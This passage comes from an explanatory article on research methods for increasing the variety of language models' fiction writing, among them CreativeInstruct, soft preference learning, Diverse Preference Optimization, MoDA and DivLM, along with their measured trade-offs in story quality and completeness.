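The method needs two models in memory, and it needs the base model, which some developers don't release. Wang and colleagues also warn that more varied output could include more harmful output, so they recommend a separate content filter.

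Sahu and colleagues removed the need for a second model. They used the two-model method to write 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing requests, and put markers around the passages that came mainly from the base model. Then they trained the assistant on these answers. The resulting model, CreativeInstruct, has learned when to write more like a base model and inserts the markers itself.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average difference in meaning between stories by 48%. Sahu and colleagues report a 63% gain in the variety of plot structure, but the scores in their table give a gain of 49%. Names also became more varied, with the share of proper nouns that were unique among stories from the same prompt rising from 18% to 37%. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original assistant began three times with waking to "an eerie silence", while CreativeInstruct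 opened differently each time.

Annotators judged sets of CreativeInstruct stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more varied in 57.4%, though the� second result could be due to chance. They agreed so poorly about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those judgments out and relied on automatic scores. An AI judge rated the stories from all five models tested as less relevant to the prompt and less coherent than before. For Llama, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. But a model trained to predict human preferences about writing gave four of the five models higher scores than before.

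### Changing what preference training rewards

Instead of repairing a trained model, developers can change the training. Slocum and colleagues start from the KL penalty, which combines two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the model writes things the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The usual objective gives both terms the weight β, but soft preference learning gives entropy a weight of its own, λ:

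$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimal model is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

In the earlier example, 55% of raters prefer the closed ending and β is 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the closed ending appears 73% of the time instead of 88%. With λ at 1, it appears 55% of the time, which matches the raters' split.

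The formula also suggests why λ can't rise indefinitely. The reference model helps to keep the text grammatical, but a higher λ lowers the exponent β/λ and so weakens that model's influence. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, a sentence that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward widens the gap.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It had a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. Quality still fell at high settings, though the text never became mostly nonsense. Even a moderate setting, with λ at twice β, visibly harms the writing. In one of the printed stories, a doctor is watching over her unconscious sister when she thinks, without explanation,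 of someone called Brenden, and the last sentence makes little sense.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes which answers are paired. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method takes the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the loser, which works directly against typicality bias. An answer with the accountant bear could then beat one with an ambling bear, even if the ambling bear scored slightly higher.

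The 74.6% increase in "story diversity" reported in the paper's abstract comes from a task in which the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The reward model's score on that task was 6.4% lower than with DPO. The gain was much smaller for full stories, which the original model wrote from keywords supplied by the newly trained model. Sixteen of these stories with the same title contained about 814 different words, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the model before training.

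The results for invented characters are more impressive and closer to the problem of Elara. Lanchantin and colleagues asked for 10,000 random characters and divided the number of different first names by the number of valid answers. A model trained with a version of DPO that generated new answers during training scored 12%, while one trained with their method scored 52%. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, scored under 3%.

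Training for variety can also make a model less able to finish a story. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with Diversified DPO, a 2025 method by John Joon Young Chung and colleagues that favours answers whose meaning is further from that of other answers to the same prompt. The stories were very different from each other, but only 1.7% were complete, compared with 73% before training, and human evaluators rated their quality 1.8 out of 5. Chung and colleagues' original models may well have done better, because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used their own data and were testing a rival method.

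### Rewarding a group of stories for being different

Some newer methods score a group of stories together instead of one at a time.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains a model to answer the same request in six roles. Each role is only a number in the prompt ("You are role 1"), with no description of a personality. An answer earns a reward for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a minimum that depends on the prompt. The minimum is meant to stop the model from earning rewards for rubbish. If the user leaves out the role, the model behaves as usual, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

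For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while Lanchantin and colleagues' method reached 0.27. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 for the original.

The quality results are mixed. On NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without reasoning but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning, where variety also increased most. For the open-ended prompts, the "quality" column reports accuracy on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. These tests can show whether the model has become less capable, but they don't measure how good its creative answers are.

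One printed example also suggests that the roles introduce a new kind of repetition. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named five other books as well, but their answers include four titles containing "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A measure based on meaning may well treat these as different books, despite the similar titles.

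Solati Dehkordi and Lampos designed DivLM specifically for stories. It rewards a group of ten stories for covering different genres, tones and styles and for not sharing names. A story earns this reward only if it passes most of the checks that it follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks from the assistant. The model also loses reward for incoherent text.

The average group of stories from DivLM covered 38% of the genres, compared with 21% for the original Llama assistant. Nearly all of DivLM's stories were complete. Human evaluators rated DivLM 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for variety, well above Diversified DPO on both. The average difference in meaning between stories, which the training didn't reward directly, rose from 42% of the human level to 76%.

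The reward for genre, tone and style is highest when the stories are spread evenly across the categories. That gives developers a measurable target, but there is no reason to think a third of all stories about a funeral should be funny. The categories also leave out some kinds of variety, so ten stories could differ in genre, tone, style and names but all end with the hero explaining what they have learned.

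CreativeInstruct, MoDA and DivLM all improve on the older methods in at least some tests, but they use different models, prompts and measures, so their scores don't show which is best. All three were also tested on fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### More training on human fiction

Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers brought variety close to the human level in Skobelev and colleagues' experiments with surveys and programs. Restoring variety may be harder in fiction, because stories are long and a model can learn to vary them without learning to finish them.

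In the first stage of DivLM, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the base model further on about 18 million tokens of fiction, mostly from books, then added back 60% of the difference between the original assistant's weights and the base model's. Adding back more made the model more reliable but less varied. At 60%, the stories differed more from each other than the original assistant's did, but the share of complete stories fell from 73% to 11%. That share recovered only after the second stage, which used rewards for quality.

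Training a model on one author's books aims to improve its prose rather than its variety. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human and AI excerpts, and this training changed the result in the AI's favor. This suggests that a model's default prose isn't the best it can produce. But a model that has learned one novelist's voice may use it for every story.

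### Suppressed or erased?

When a prompt alone restores variety, training can't have erased it, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. After DPO, Tülu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests.

DPO roughly halved the score for direct requests, but the score with verbalized sampling stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. DPO therefore changed what the model writes by default much more than what it can write when asked for a range of responses. The remaining gap to the base model's 45.4% was already there after SFT. Failed poems probably account for some of that gap, and some may be variety that this prompt can't elicit.

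The recovered variety may also differ from the base model's. A model that writes five stories in one reply has the first four in its context when it starts the fifth, so it can avoid repeating itself even if it can't estimate well how common each kind of story should be. Zhang and colleagues tested this with US states. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave them, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, but nobody has comparable frequencies for bear stories.

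These experiments measured differences in meaning, wording, names, plot structure and, in DivLM, tone. None measured whether an ending stays open, whether readers have reason to doubt a narrator, or whether a villain is convincing. A model asked for five different endings may still write five in which the seal climbs out and explains herself. Jun and colleagues' method for villains and Sui and colleagues' detailed planning come closer to addressing these qualities, because each targets a particular weakness in a story.
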